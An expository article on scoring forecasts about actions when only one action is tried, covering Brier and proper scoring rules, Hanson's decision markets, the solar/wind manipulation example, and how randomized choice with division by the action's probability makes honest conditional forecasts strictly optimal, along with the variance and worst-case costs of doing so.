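# Randomized decisions and probability-weighted scores for honest conditional forecasts

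## Scoring forecasts about actions when only one action is tried (1950 to 2010)

A decision maker choosing among several actions often wants a forecast for each, such as the chance of a profit if the company invests in solar energy and the chance if it invests in wind. A conditional forecast is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, one for each possible action. The usual way to get honest forecasts from people is to pay them for accuracy, and the theory of how to do this is old and works well for events the forecaster cannot influence. Honest conditional forecasts are harder to get because the company makes only one investment and never learns what the other would have earned, so part of the forecast always goes unchecked. The forecast also influences which investment the company makes, and therefore which part gets checked. A forecaster can sometimes earn more by lying than by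 telling the truth, and the lie can lead the decision maker to choose the worse action.

One remedy is to choose the action partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken, and to divide the forecaster's score by the probability of choosing the action that was taken. Each step addresses a specific flaw in the usual way of paying for forecasts.

### Paying for honest probabilities

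Much of the early work came from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) worried that forecasters who know the grading formula may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out what the formula favours than what the weather will do. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be graded by squared error. The error for each possible outcome is the stated probability minus 1 if the outcome happened, or minus 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared errors for each forecast, averaged over all forecasts. It ranges from 0 for a perfect record to 2 for the worst possible one.

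Brier illustrated his score with ten forecasts of rain or no rain, where it rained on three occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by stating a 30 percent chance of rain every time, which scores 0.42. Stating 20 percent every time scores 0.44, which is slightly worse. The forecasts in Brier's example, which did distinguish between occasions, scored 0.19.

Later writers mostly turn the sign around so that higher is better. In that form a scoring rule is a formula s(p, ω) that pays a forecaster according to the forecast p and the outcome ω that the world then produces. The quadratic score is

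s(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σ p(x)²

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. For a single forecast this is just 1 minus Brier's squared error.

The forecaster does not know ω in advance but has a belief q about it. The expected score, S(p, q), is the average of the possible payments, weighted by their probabilities under q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition: a rule is proper if reporting q maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat payment of $5 is proper, because an honest forecaster loses nothing by it. Strictness matters because such a payment gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

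For the quadratic score, two lines of algebra show that honesty is the unique best report:

S(p, q) = 2 Σ p(x)q(x) − Σ p(x)²

S(p, q) = Σ q(x)² − Σ (p(x) − q(x))²

The first sum in the second line does not depend on the forecaster's report. The last sum is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero only when the two are the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks a venture has a 1/3 chance of profit. An honest report has an expected score of 5/9, while a report of 2/3 has an expected score of 3/9. The loss of 2/9 equals the squared distance between the two distributions.

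Many other formulas have the same property. The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterization for general outcome spaces in 2007. The general construction starts from a strictly convex function g, which can be pictured as a bowl-shaped surface over all possible forecasts. Reporting p selects the plane that touches the bowl at p, and the expected score is that plane's height at the forecaster's true belief q. A tangent plane lies below the bowl everywhere except at the point of contact, so reporting q maximizes the expected score, which is then g(q).

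Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster with beliefs q has an expected score of g(q) = Σ q(x)², which is larger when q is close to certainty than when it is close to even odds. Honest forecasters therefore expect higher scores on more predictable questions. This is harmless in ordinary forecasting because the forecaster does not choose the question.

All of this assumes that the forecaster is risk-neutral, caring only about the average payment, and has no other stake in what happens.

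### From one forecaster to a market

A scoring rule gets one distribution out of one person. Ask ten people and the result is ten distributions, with no obvious way to merge them. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, called the literature on pooling such opinions "mostly discouraging" and proposed that the forecasters share a single scoring rule in sequence. There is always one current public forecast. Anyone may replace it at any time, and whoever does so receives the net score, the score of the new report minus the score of the report before it:

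s(p_new, ω) − s(p_old, ω)

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), Hanson explained that each newcomer is paid for the new report and agrees to pay what the previous reporter is owed. Someone who makes the forecast worse loses money, so participants must put down a deposit.

Honest reporting remains the best strategy after this change because the newcomer cannot alter the old report, so subtracting that report's score does not change the best choice of p_new. The sponsor's total payment also stays small, because the intermediate reports' scores cancel when all the net scores are added, leaving the score of the last report minus the score of the opening one. With the quadratic score, two outcomes and an opening forecast of even odds, the sponsor pays at most half a unit in total, however many people take part.

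The argument has a gap when a person can report more than once, because they might first mislead the others and then profit by correcting them. Chen and colleagues therefore state the honesty result for myopic forecasters, who maximize the expected score of their current report and ignore its effect on later reports.

### One market for each action

Hanson had by then already suggested using markets to advise on decisions. In *My Best Idea*, a look back from 2026, he dates the first posting to 25 April 1996 and adds that trials have started to appear only in the last few years. The posting, *Policy Markets*, by Hanson, took the coming US presidential election as its example. Let people bet on whether the United States will go to war, and call off all the bets if Bill Clinton is not re-elected. The odds in that market estimate the chance of war given Clinton. A second market, whose bets are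 off if Clinton wins, estimates the chance of war given somebody else, and the difference between the two prices is advice to voters. (Whether it measures what electing Clinton would cause is a separate difficulty.)

The same prices can come from assets that never need cancelling. One asset pays $1 if Clinton wins and there is a war, and another pays $1 if Clinton wins. If the first trades at 6 cents and the second at 60, the implied chance of war if Clinton wins is 10 percent.

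Hanson gave the idea its current name in 1999, and his talk *Decision Markets* (1999) applied it to questions such as the expected level of crime given gun control. The idea appealed because speculative markets seemed good at gathering scattered information. Hanson noted that internal markets at Hewlett-Packard had beaten the company's official printer-sales forecasts 6 times out of 8. Eight comparisons are weak evidence by themselves, but he could also point to orange juice futures, whose prices improve on government weather forecasts.

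Chen and colleagues describe the forecasts such a market must collect as a table with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. Each row is a probability distribution over the outcomes. The table a forecaster states is the report P, and the table the forecaster believes is the belief Q. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a television network with one free slot and two new shows. The network wants to know each show's chance of drawing ten million viewers, but it can air only one.

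In these terms, Hanson's proposal uses one market scoring rule per row. The decision maker reads the final table, picks an action, and pays net scores in the market for that action once the outcome is known. The other markets are void, so nobody in them wins or loses anything.

This works when the traders' forecasts have no influence on which action happens, as when a few hobbyists bet on the consequences of a national election. The expected payment in each market is then the chance that the market counts, multiplied by an ordinary expected net score. Because that chance is positive and the trader cannot change it, honesty remains the best policy. But a decision market is meant to influence the action, and Chen and Kash observe that Hanson did not analyze how this affects incentives.

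### The solar and wind example

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The last expert to report in the market thinks the current forecast is far too optimistic about solar and exactly right about wind.

| Action | Chance of profit, current forecast | Chance of profit, expert's belief |
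|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Suppose first that the expert is honest and lowers the solar forecast to 1/3. Wind now looks better, at 2/5, and the company invests in wind. The solar market is void, so the expert earns nothing for correcting it. The wind market counts, but the expert left its forecast unchanged, so the net score there is 0 whatever happens. The expert's expected payment is therefore 0.

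Now suppose the expert gives the honest 1/3 for solar and also claims that wind has no chance at all of making a profit. Solar looks better and the company invests in solar. If solar makes a profit, the quadratic score of the expert's solar report is 2/3 − 5/9 and that of the earlier report is 4/3 − 5/9, for a net score of −2/3. If solar makes a loss, the two figures change places and the net score is +2/3. The expert puts the chance of profit at 1/3, so the expected payment is

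(1/3)(−2/3) + (2/3)(2/3) = 2/9.

The absurd claim about wind costs nothing, because the claim itself caused the company to void the only market that could have exposed it.

By the expert's own estimate, the lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 2/5 to 1/3. The honest report would have led the company to switch from solar, which it would have chosen under the old forecast, to the better investment. Yet the scheme gives the expert no reward for this correction, the same as for staying silent. The expert receives a reward of 2/9 for making the same correction and adding a falsehood that stops the company from acting on it.

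Screening out extreme reports would not help much. Any wind figure below 1/3 has the same effect as a figure of 0, and the expert could also report wind truthfully and overstate solar instead. Reporting 41 percent for solar, just above wind's 40, again leads the company to choose solar. The solar market is the one that gets scored, so this lie lowers the expert's expected payment, but only by the squared distance between 41 percent and the expert's true 1/3, from about 0.22 to about 0.21.

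The same problem can arise without a market, when there is no earlier forecast and the company pays a single expert the plain quadratic score for whichever action it takes. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert's expected score is 13/25, or 0.52. If the expert understates wind's prospects, the company chooses solar and the expected score is 5/9, or about 0.56. The expert prefers solar only because its outcome is more predictable, since odds of one to two are further from even than odds of two to three. The quadratic score gives higher average scores on more predictable questions, which is harmless unless the forecaster can choose the question.

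### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010, for actions with two possible outcomes, one good and one bad. They studied deterministic decision rules, which are functions that turn the final report into a choice of action without randomizing. According to Chen and Kash, they showed that no such rule can be paired with a strictly proper scoring rule. For a single expert and a decision maker who always chooses the action most likely to succeed, they found a scoring rule that gives the expert a strict incentive to report truthfully on the chosen action, but not on the others. In a market where several forecasters report in turn and the decision maker always chooses the best-looking action, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy. They left open what happens if the decision maker randomizes.

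The algebra of the net score shows where the market version breaks. Write R(a) for the probability that the decision maker takes action a after seeing the final report, P_a and Q_a for the rows of the report and the belief that concern action a, and P′_a for the same row of the report before. The last forecaster in Hanson's scheme expects to earn

Σ R(a) [S(P_a, Q_a) − S(P′_a, Q_a)]

summed over all the actions. In an ordinary market the score of the earlier report is a constant that the forecaster can ignore. Here R(a) multiplies it, and R(a) depends on what the forecaster says. The expert in the solar and wind case profits by moving all the weight onto the row where the earlier forecast was worst.

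A repair has to remove R(a) from the forecaster's calculation, so that forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision. It has to work even for forecasters in the middle of the sequence, who do not yet know the final report and so do not know R(a). It also has to ensure that every forecaster expects to lose by making a false statement about any row of the table, including the rows for actions that look bad. If R(a) is zero, a forecaster loses nothing by making a false statement about a, because a will not be tried and no outcome can count against the statement. A decision maker who wants a strict incentive for honesty about every action therefore cannot promise always to take the action that looks best.

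## Dividing the score by the probability of the action (2011 to 2014)

In the spring of 2011, Chen and Kash left open whether any randomized decision rule, paired with a suitable scoring rule, gives forecasters good incentives in a decision market. By December, they and their colleagues had an answer. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) kept Hanson's sequence of public reports, and added the random draw of an action and the division of the score by that action's probability.

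### How the payment works

1. The decision maker publishes an opening table of forecasts. Forecasters replace it one after another until the market closes, and the last table is the final report.
2. The decision maker applies a decision rule R to the final report. This gives each action a a probability R(a), and every R(a) is above zero.
3. A random draw with these probabilities selects one action, and the decision maker takes it.
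4. The world produces an outcome ω.
5. Each forecaster receives the net score for the row of the action taken, divided by R(a):

[s(P_a, ω) − s(P′_a, ω)] / R(a)

As before, P_a is the new row for that action and P′_a the earlier one. Without a market, a single expert receives s(P_a, ω)/R(a). The rule s can be any strictly proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic score. The whole formula is a decision scoring rule, meaning it may depend on the action taken, the probabilities of all the actions, the forecast and the outcome.

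To see why this works, leave the earlier report aside for a moment. Before the draw, a forecaster with beliefs Q who reports P expects

Σ R(a) Σ Q_a(ω) s(P_a, ω)/R(a) = Σ S(P_a, Q_a)

where the outer sum on the left runs over actions and the inner one over outcomes. R(a) appears once as the chance of drawing action a and once as the divisor, and the two cancel. An action with a 5 percent chance gets scored one time in twenty, at twenty times the score. What remains is one ordinary expected score for each action, as if the forecaster took part in a separate prediction market on each action and all of those markets paid out. Each term on the right depends on one row of the report and is largest when that row is honest, so the honest table is the unique best report.

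The same cancellation applies to the earlier report, which makes the expected net score

Σ [S(P_a, Q_a) − S(P′_a, Q_a)]

R(a) no longer multiplies the bracket, as it did in Hanson's scheme, so the second term is a constant again.

Forecasters in the middle of the sequence do not need to know R, because the sum is the same for every R with full support. It also does no harm if later forecasters bring news that changes both R and the prospects of each action. In each state the market might end in, the weighted payment averages out to what the separate markets would pay, and averaging over all those states gives the forecaster's present expectation. But the draw has to be truly random. If the decision maker influenced it using private knowledge of which investment was about to do well, the outcomes that count towards the score would no longer be a fair sample.

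### Solar and wind again

Suppose the energy company chooses the investment that looks better in the final report with probability 90 percent, and the other with probability 10 percent. As before, the last expert sees a market forecast of 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but believes the true chances of profit are 1/3 and 2/5. The table compares what happens when the expert reports both beliefs honestly with what happens when the expert reports 1/3 for solar but 0 for wind.

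| Report | Action drawn | Probability | Expected net score before dividing | After dividing | Contribution to expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Solar | 0.1 | 2/9 | 2.22 | 0.22 |
| Honest | Wind | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Solar | 0.9 | 2/9 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| False | Wind | 0.1 | −0.32 | −3.20 | −0.32 |

The honest expert now expects a score of 2/9, the same as a lying expert expected under Hanson's scheme. The false report has an expected score of 2/9 − 0.32, or about −0.10, where 0.32 is the squared distance between the claim about wind and the expert's belief about it. Neither figure depends on how the company splits the probabilities, so the last column would be the same for a 99 to 1 split or a 50 to 50 split. The subtler lie, overstating solar at 41 percent, now lowers the expert's expected score by about 0.01 with no offsetting gain.

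Randomizing without dividing would still have rewarded lying. If the company randomized 90 to 10 but paid plain net scores, the honest expert would expect 0.1 × 2/9, or about 0.02, and the lying expert would expect 0.9 × 2/9 − 0.1 × 0.32, or about 0.17. The company would occasionally invest in wind and expose the lie, but lying would also raise the chance of collecting the reward for the solar correction from one in ten to nine in ten.

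The mechanism also works for a single expert with no earlier forecast to beat. That expert used to prefer solar because its outcome is more predictable. With the division, an honest forecast has an expected score of 5/9 + 13/25, about 1.08, whatever the company's probabilities of choosing each investment, so the expert has no reason to care which one it makes.

In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overwhelmed teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each midterm. If some questions are more likely to come up than others, students will concentrate on those and neglect the rest. Suppose a student deserves 7 points on question 1 and 4 on question 2, and the assistant grades question 1 with probability 0.8. Dividing by the probability gives the student either 7/0.8 = 8.75 or 4/0.2 = 20. The average over the draw is 0.8 × 8.75 + 0.2 ×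 20 = 11, which is the full mark for the test. An extra point on either question then raises the expected grade by exactly one point. Without the division it would add 0.8 on question 1 and only 0.2 on question 2. (Statisticians call the same correction inverse propensity weighting.)

### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that no payment formula can give a forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every action unless the decision maker accepts some risk of taking bad actions.

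The proof compares two beliefs. Suppose that after some final report the company is certain to choose solar. Take two experts who agree about solar, while one thinks wind has a 2/5 chance of profit and the other thinks it has a 1/10 chance. For any report they might make, the two experts expect the same payment, because they disagree only about wind, and the wind row of a belief appears in the expected score only in terms multiplied by R(wind), which is zero. So a report that is best for one expert is also best for the other. But a strict incentive would require each expert's only best report to be their own belief, which is impossible because the two beliefs differ. The proof assumes nothing about the payment formula, so it also applies to formulas that use the probabilities in some other way.

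Othman and Sandholm had shown this for decision makers who never randomize, and the new result extends it to those who randomize over a shortlist. If a company draws among the three best-looking of ten projects and divides the score by the probability of the project drawn, a forecaster risks nothing by misdescribing the seven projects left out. The old manipulation also returns, because a forecaster can gain by exaggerating a project's prospects to get it onto the shortlist when the current forecast for it is badly wrong.

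The theorem concerns only strict incentives, so a flat payment is still proper for every decision rule. The theorem also sets no minimum probability, so the decision maker can take its favourite action with a probability as close to one as it likes. However, the largest possible payment grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

### Every formula that works

Dividing an ordinary score by R(a) is the simplest solution, and Chen and colleagues also described all the others. They required that the expected score of a report not depend on the probabilities in the draw, and that only the honest report maximize it.

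Independence from the draw follows from the requirement that honest reporting be the best policy whatever the final report turns out to be. An honest forecaster who could switch the draw from one set of probabilities to another must not expect to gain from switching in either direction. Expected net scores must therefore be the same under every draw, whatever the earlier report was. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference table then turns any formula that works in a market into one with both properties, without changing any net score.

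According to the 2014 theorem, a decision rule and a payment formula have the two properties exactly when the rule has full support and the payment has the form

score = G(P) − G′ : P + G′(a, ω)/R(a)

- P is the forecaster's table.
- G is a strictly convex function that assigns a number to every possible table. It is the bowl-shaped surface behind ordinary scoring rules, now built over whole tables instead of single distributions.
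- G′ is a subgradient of G at P. This is a table of slopes, one for each action and outcome, which together describe a plane that touches the bowl at P. Where the bowl is smooth, the slopes are its partial derivatives.
- The colon means: multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products.
- G′(a, ω) is the slope for the action taken and the outcome observed.
- R(a) is the probability of that action under the final report.

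One direction of the proof is short. To find the expected score, multiply the payment in each case by its probability, R(a)Q_a(ω), and add up. The first two terms of the formula are the same in every case and the probabilities sum to 1, so these terms come through unchanged. In the third term R(a) cancels. The result is

V(P, Q) = G(P) − G′ : P + G′ : Q = G(P) + G′ : (Q − P)

As with ordinary scoring rules, this is the height at Q of the plane that touches the bowl at P, so it is less than G(Q) unless P equals Q. The honest report is therefore the unique best one, and the expression no longer depends on R.

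For the other direction, let V(P, Q) be the expected score under any payment formula that has the two properties, and let G(Q) = V(Q, Q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster. For a fixed report P, V(P, Q) is a weighted sum of the entries of Q, so its graph is a plane over the space of beliefs. Because honest reports maximize the expected score, G(Q) is the height of the highest of these planes at Q, and the upper edge of a collection of planes is convex. Let the slope G′(a, ω) be the payment for action a and outcome ω, multiplied by R(a). Then G(P) + G′ : (Q − P) equals V(P, Q), which is below G(Q) for every false report. The slopes therefore form a subgradient, and G is strictly convex. They also satisfy G′ : P = G(P), so the first two terms of the formula cancel, and the remaining term, G′(a, ω)/R(a), is the original payment.

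The 2011 paper states the result differently. With |A| for the number of actions, its formula is

score = [G(P) − G′ : P + |A| G′(a, ω)] / (|A| R(a))

In the 2011 formula R(a) divides everything, whereas in the 2014 version it divides only the last term. The two agree because the slopes are fixed only up to a constant for each action. Each row of a forecast table sums to 1, so each row of Q − P sums to 0, and adding the same constant to all the slopes in a row leaves G′ : (Q − P) unchanged. If (G(P) − G′ : P)/|A| is added to every slope, the first two terms of the 2014 formula cancel and the last becomes the 2011 formula.

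The freedom to shift slopes changes what forecasters receive in particular cases, though not what they expect. Let G(P) be the sum of the squares of all the entries, so that the slopes are simply 2P_a(ω). An honest expert without a market, facing a 10 percent chance of solar and a 90 percent chance of wind, would receive these amounts if the decision maker put the unshifted slopes into each formula:

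| Case | Quadratic score divided by R(a) | 2011 formula | 2014 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, profit | 1.11 | 1.29 | 5.59 |
| Solar, loss | 7.78 | 7.96 | 12.26 |
| Wind, profit | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Wind, loss | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Expected payment | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

In every column, the payments for a loss and a profit differ by 6.67 for solar and by 0.44 for wind. The part of the payment that depends on the outcome is always a difference in slopes divided by R(a), so shifting the slopes cannot make it smaller. In a market, the slopes come from the forecaster's own report and R comes from the final report, so the slopes need not shrink when R(a) does.

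The result applies beyond decisions. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, considered any scheme that asks someone for private information and whose expected reward, for each possible report, is a linear function of that information plus a constant. Such a scheme makes truth-telling optimal exactly when the expected rewards are planes touching a convex surface. This covers ordinary scoring rules and forecasts for decisions, where the expected score is a weighted sum of the entries in the belief table. It also covers selling to a single buyer, where the private information is what each possible allocation is worth to the buyer and the surface is the buyer's surplus.

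The general theorem also covers a case that the original proofs did not address, in which a decision maker knows in advance that only certain beliefs are possible. Frongillo and Kash showed that this knowledge makes no new scoring rules available if the excluded beliefs are averages of permitted ones, because a rule that works for the permitted beliefs always extends to their averages. Knowing that people think only in whole percentages, for example, does not widen the choice of scoring rules.

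### The exception for a single expert

With one expert and no market, the expert's report is scored and also sets the probabilities. The slopes and the probabilities therefore change together, which allows a narrow exception to the requirement of full support. Chen and Kash, who worked out this case first, showed that a strictly proper scoring rule can exist for a decision rule that sometimes gives an action zero probability, provided that whenever a report makes R(a) zero, all the slopes in the row for a are also zero.

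In their example, the decision maker takes each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If p_a is the reported chance for action a, the expert receives 2Σp_a − Σp_a² for a success and −Σp_a² for a failure, with both sums over all the actions. The division by the action's probability doesn't appear in these formulas because it has already cancelled against the slopes. In the energy case, an honest report leads the company to choose solar with probability 5/11 and wind with probability 6/11, and the expert's expected score is 1/9 + 4/25, about 0.27. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company is certain to invest in solar, so no outcome can contradict the claim, but the expected score falls to 1/9, about 0.11. This is because the score for a success depends on the sum of both forecasts, so understating wind reduces the expert's reward when solar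 succeeds.

This excludes wind only when the expert reports a chance of exactly zero for it, so it doesn't really avoid the problem. If the expert reports 1 percent for wind and 1/3 for solar, wind still has about a 3 percent chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues proved that something like this is unavoidable, because the reports that exclude an action are "nowhere dense". This means that arbitrarily close to any such report there are others under which every action has some chance of being chosen.

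A decision maker would rather exclude, say, every project with a forecast below 10 percent. That fails when two belief tables, X and Y, differ only in their forecasts for a project that both exclude. An expert who believes X but reports Y expects the same score as an honest expert who believes Y. Since honesty must be strictly better, an honest believer in X must expect a higher score than an honest believer in Y. Swapping X and Y gives the opposite conclusion. No decision rule can therefore exclude an action throughout a region of reports, and the authors doubted that the exception would be of any practical use.

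It also fails in a market. Chen and Kash describe a trader who agrees with the market's forecasts of an 80 percent chance of success for one action and 70 percent for the other. Under the proportional rule and its matching score, the trader does best by reporting 75 percent for each. The expected gain is only 0.005, but the change removes all the information about which action is better, and the next trader with the same beliefs will leave both forecasts at 75 percent.

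The problem arises because the weights in the earlier report's half of the net score are based on the probabilities that report would have produced, while the draw follows the final report, so R does not cancel. The December 2011 mechanism bases the weights for every report, early or late, on the probabilities used in the draw. With the same convex function G, the trader then loses 0.005 by moving both forecasts to 75 percent.

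### What forecasters need to believe

Forecasters need not know the decision rule. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker can wait for the final report, choose any probabilities above zero for the actions, and then divide the score by the probability of the action taken. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) likewise requires only that forecasters trust the rule to give every action a probability above zero. This is convenient because a company need not commit in advance to a formula for weighing profit against other goals.

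Forecasters do have to trust that the stated probabilities are the real ones. If the company states a 10 percent chance for solar but would never choose it, false claims about solar go unpenalized, as they would under a rule without full support. If the true chance of an action is instead twice the stated one, errors in the forecast for that action count double, and a forecaster who can influence the mismatch can again gain by steering the decision.

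The proofs also assume that forecasters care only about their scores. In *Prediction Markets*, Ruberry (2013) gives the example of experts who are solar energy lobbyists and may accept a lower score if a misleading report gets solar chosen. With a 90 to 10 split, a lobbyist with the beliefs of the expert above can report wind at just under 1/3 instead of 2/5. This lowers the expected score by about 0.009 and raises the chance of a solar investment from 10 to 90 percent, so the lie is worthwhile if the lobbyist's private benefit from solar is slightly more than 0.011. Larger payments for accuracy would raise that threshold, but when two options are nearly tied, the necessary lie is always small and lowers the expected score only slightly.

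Weighting stops the score from giving forecasters a reason to prefer one decision over another, but they may have other reasons. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) presents the 2014 mechanism as the way to avoid misreporting when reports drive decisions, but adds that it is unavailable if the forecaster's stake is intrinsic. In 2012, Craig Boutilier proposed a different remedy, which compensates the expert whenever the decision maker takes an action the expert likes less. But Ruberry notes that the decision maker may not know the expert's preferences precisely.

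### Several turns and linked information

All of these proofs concern myopic forecasters, so someone with several turns may still gain by misleading the others first. A wider question is whether the final report contains everything the forecasters collectively know. The theory of prediction markets has partial answers, and Chen and colleagues extend them to decision markets where a forecaster's information about one action is independent of the outcomes of the other actions. Such a decision market works like a set of separate prediction markets, so each theorem applies to each action separately.

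*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) contains the most reassuring theorem. Ostrovsky studied a fixed number of traders who each hold part of the information, plan ahead, and can revise the forecast repeatedly before a deadline. For a large class of questions, called "separable" securities, the forecast converges in every equilibrium to what the traders would conclude if they pooled their information. Roughly, a security is separable if, whatever uncertainty the traders start with, at least one of them has some chance of learning something that shifts their estimate. For any other security, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium under which the information stays hidden.

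Chen and colleagues take this to mean that aggregation always works when forecasters report a full distribution over outcomes, which seems too strong. Ostrovsky's guarantee covers securities that pay out in a single state of the world, and a state in his model specifies all the information the traders hold between them. An outcome such as "solar makes a profit" can occur in many states. Suppose solar will be profitable exactly when two independent facts are both true or both false, each fact is equally likely to be true or false, and each of two experts knows one of them. Either expert alone puts the chance of profit at one half, so neither will change a forecast of one half, although together they know the answer. Dividing by R(a) does not help, because both experts are already honest.

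Even when the forecast converges, it may converge late. Ostrovsky reviews earlier studies of markets with the logarithmic score, which found that honest reporting at every turn is an equilibrium if the traders' signals are independent given the outcome. Honest reporting is generally not an equilibrium if the signals are unconditionally independent and together determine the outcome.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less once the other is available, as with a barometer reading and a look at the clouds. They are complements if each makes the other more valuable, as with temperature and dew point, which predict rain best when compared. Under strong versions of these definitions, the paper shows that traders with substitutes reveal what they know immediately in every equilibrium, and traders with complements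 delay as long as possible. A sponsor cannot in general prevent this delay by choosing a different scoring rule, since Chen and Waggoner found no universal way to turn given signals into substitutes.

Most real decisions don't meet the independence condition. For example, an expert who learns that electricity prices will fall should lower the forecasts for both solar and wind. The proof for myopic forecasters still holds, because it applies to any table of beliefs. But a forecaster with several turns can use the solar row to influence what others think about wind. Chen and Kash mention work by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami on the same problem in pairs of related prediction markets, where a trader may misreport in one market to mislead a trader in the other and then profit there.

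*Securities Based Decision Markets* is more optimistic. Because a forecaster has the same expected payoff as in separate markets, the paper infers that earlier findings on strategic behaviour and the timing of reports also apply to decision markets. The expected payoffs are equal, but this does not make the forecasters' information about different actions independent. Chen and colleagues left open the question of when a decision market with linked information gathers everything its forecasters know.

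## What it costs to give every action a chance

To get honest forecasts, a company can give every investment some chance of being chosen, but this has three drawbacks. The company sometimes makes a worse investment than it could have. It must be able to cover the largest payment that the weighting can produce. The payments also vary widely around their average, which burdens both the forecasters and the company. If the company lowers the probability of the worse investment, it makes that investment less often, but the largest possible payment grows and the payments vary more.

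### The three costs in the solar example

In the earlier example, the expert lowers the market's forecast for solar from 2/3 to 1/3 and leaves wind at 2/5. Wind now looks better, but the company still chooses solar with some small probability r. When it does, its chance of a profit is 1/3 instead of 2/5, so the random draw lowers its overall chance of a profit by r/15. If r is 5 percent, the overall chance is 39.7 percent, compared with 40 percent if the company always chose wind and 33.3 percent if it had trusted the old forecast and chosen solar. Exploration, which means taking an action that looks inferior because the random draw selected it, reduces the chance of a profit here by much less than the expert's correction raises it.

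The decision maker loses more when the draw selects the inferior action more often. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated a decision market with learning programs as forecasters. The decision maker had to pick one of two urns, whose types were hidden, and wanted a red one. Each program saw the colour of a ball from one of the urns and revised the public forecast. The decision maker then took the better-looking urn with 90 percent probability and the other with 10 percent. The final forecasts came very close to those of an ideal statistician who had seen all of those balls, but the decision maker still picked fewer red urns than that statistician would have. Wang and Pfeiffer attribute the gap to the random draw.

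The payments behave differently. Before weighting, the expert's net score is zero for wind and plus or minus 2/3 for solar, with a mean of 2/9 for solar. After weighting, the expert receives nothing with probability 1 − r, and plus or minus (2/3)/r with probability r. The mean is still 2/9. The mean of the squared payment is r × (4/9)/r², or 4/(9r), which gives

variance = 4/(9r) − 4/81

When r is small the first term dominates, and the standard deviation is roughly (2/3)/√r.

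| Chance of solar | Reduction in the chance of a profit (percentage points) | Expected payment | Largest payment, up or down | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.22 | 667 | 21 |

Halving the chance of solar halves the loss from exploration, doubles the largest payment and raises the standard deviation by about 41 percent.

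With so much variation, a single payment says almost nothing about whether the expert was right. Averaging over many similar decisions helps, but slowly. The expert's average payment has a standard deviation as small as its mean only after 9/r − 1 independent decisions, which is 17 decisions at a 50 percent chance of solar, 179 at 5 percent and 899 at 1 percent. This matters most when the forecaster is a program that learns from its scores. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that in machine learning "arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data". (Statisticians who use the same weights have several ways to reduce the variance.)

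With more actions, the variance is

Σ M(a)/R(a) − (expected payment)²

where M(a) is the expected square of the forecaster's unweighted net score for action a. A row that the forecaster left alone has M(a) = 0 and adds nothing, however rare the action. The risk therefore falls on people who revise the forecasts for unlikely actions, and those are often the people who made the actions unlikely. Compare the solar expert with a colleague who has good news, and who raises solar from 1/3 to 2/3 so that the company chooses it with probability 95 percent. The colleague also expects 2/9, but the payment is plus or minus 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.65. The bearer of bad news faces a standard deviation of 3.0 and usually receives nothing.

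### Why the worst-case loss can be unbounded

Under the quadratic score, the sponsor of an ordinary market that opens at even odds between two outcomes loses at most half a unit. In a decision market, that maximum is divided by R(a), the probability assigned to the action taken. The sponsor can therefore lose up to 10 units if that probability was 5 percent, and up to 50 if it was 1 percent.

Forecasters can lose even more. An example in *Securities Based Decision Markets* uses the logarithmic score and two actions with opening forecasts of even odds. A forecaster raises the forecast for the first outcome to 88 percent under one action and lowers it to 27 percent under the other. Before weighting, the forecaster would lose about 1.43 if the company takes the first action and the forecast turns out badly, or gain about 0.57 if it turns out well. When the first action has a 5 percent chance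 of being chosen, weighting raises the forecaster's possible loss to about 29 and the sponsor's to about 11. When it has a 95 percent chance, the forecaster's larger possible loss is on the other action, at about 12.

Chen and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no upper limit whenever the final report can push the probability of some action arbitrarily close to zero. Giving every action a positive probability does not prevent this, but a fixed minimum probability does if the scoring rule is bounded, as the quadratic score is. A company that keeps every probability at 1 percent or higher, whatever the forecasters report, can multiply a score by at most 100.

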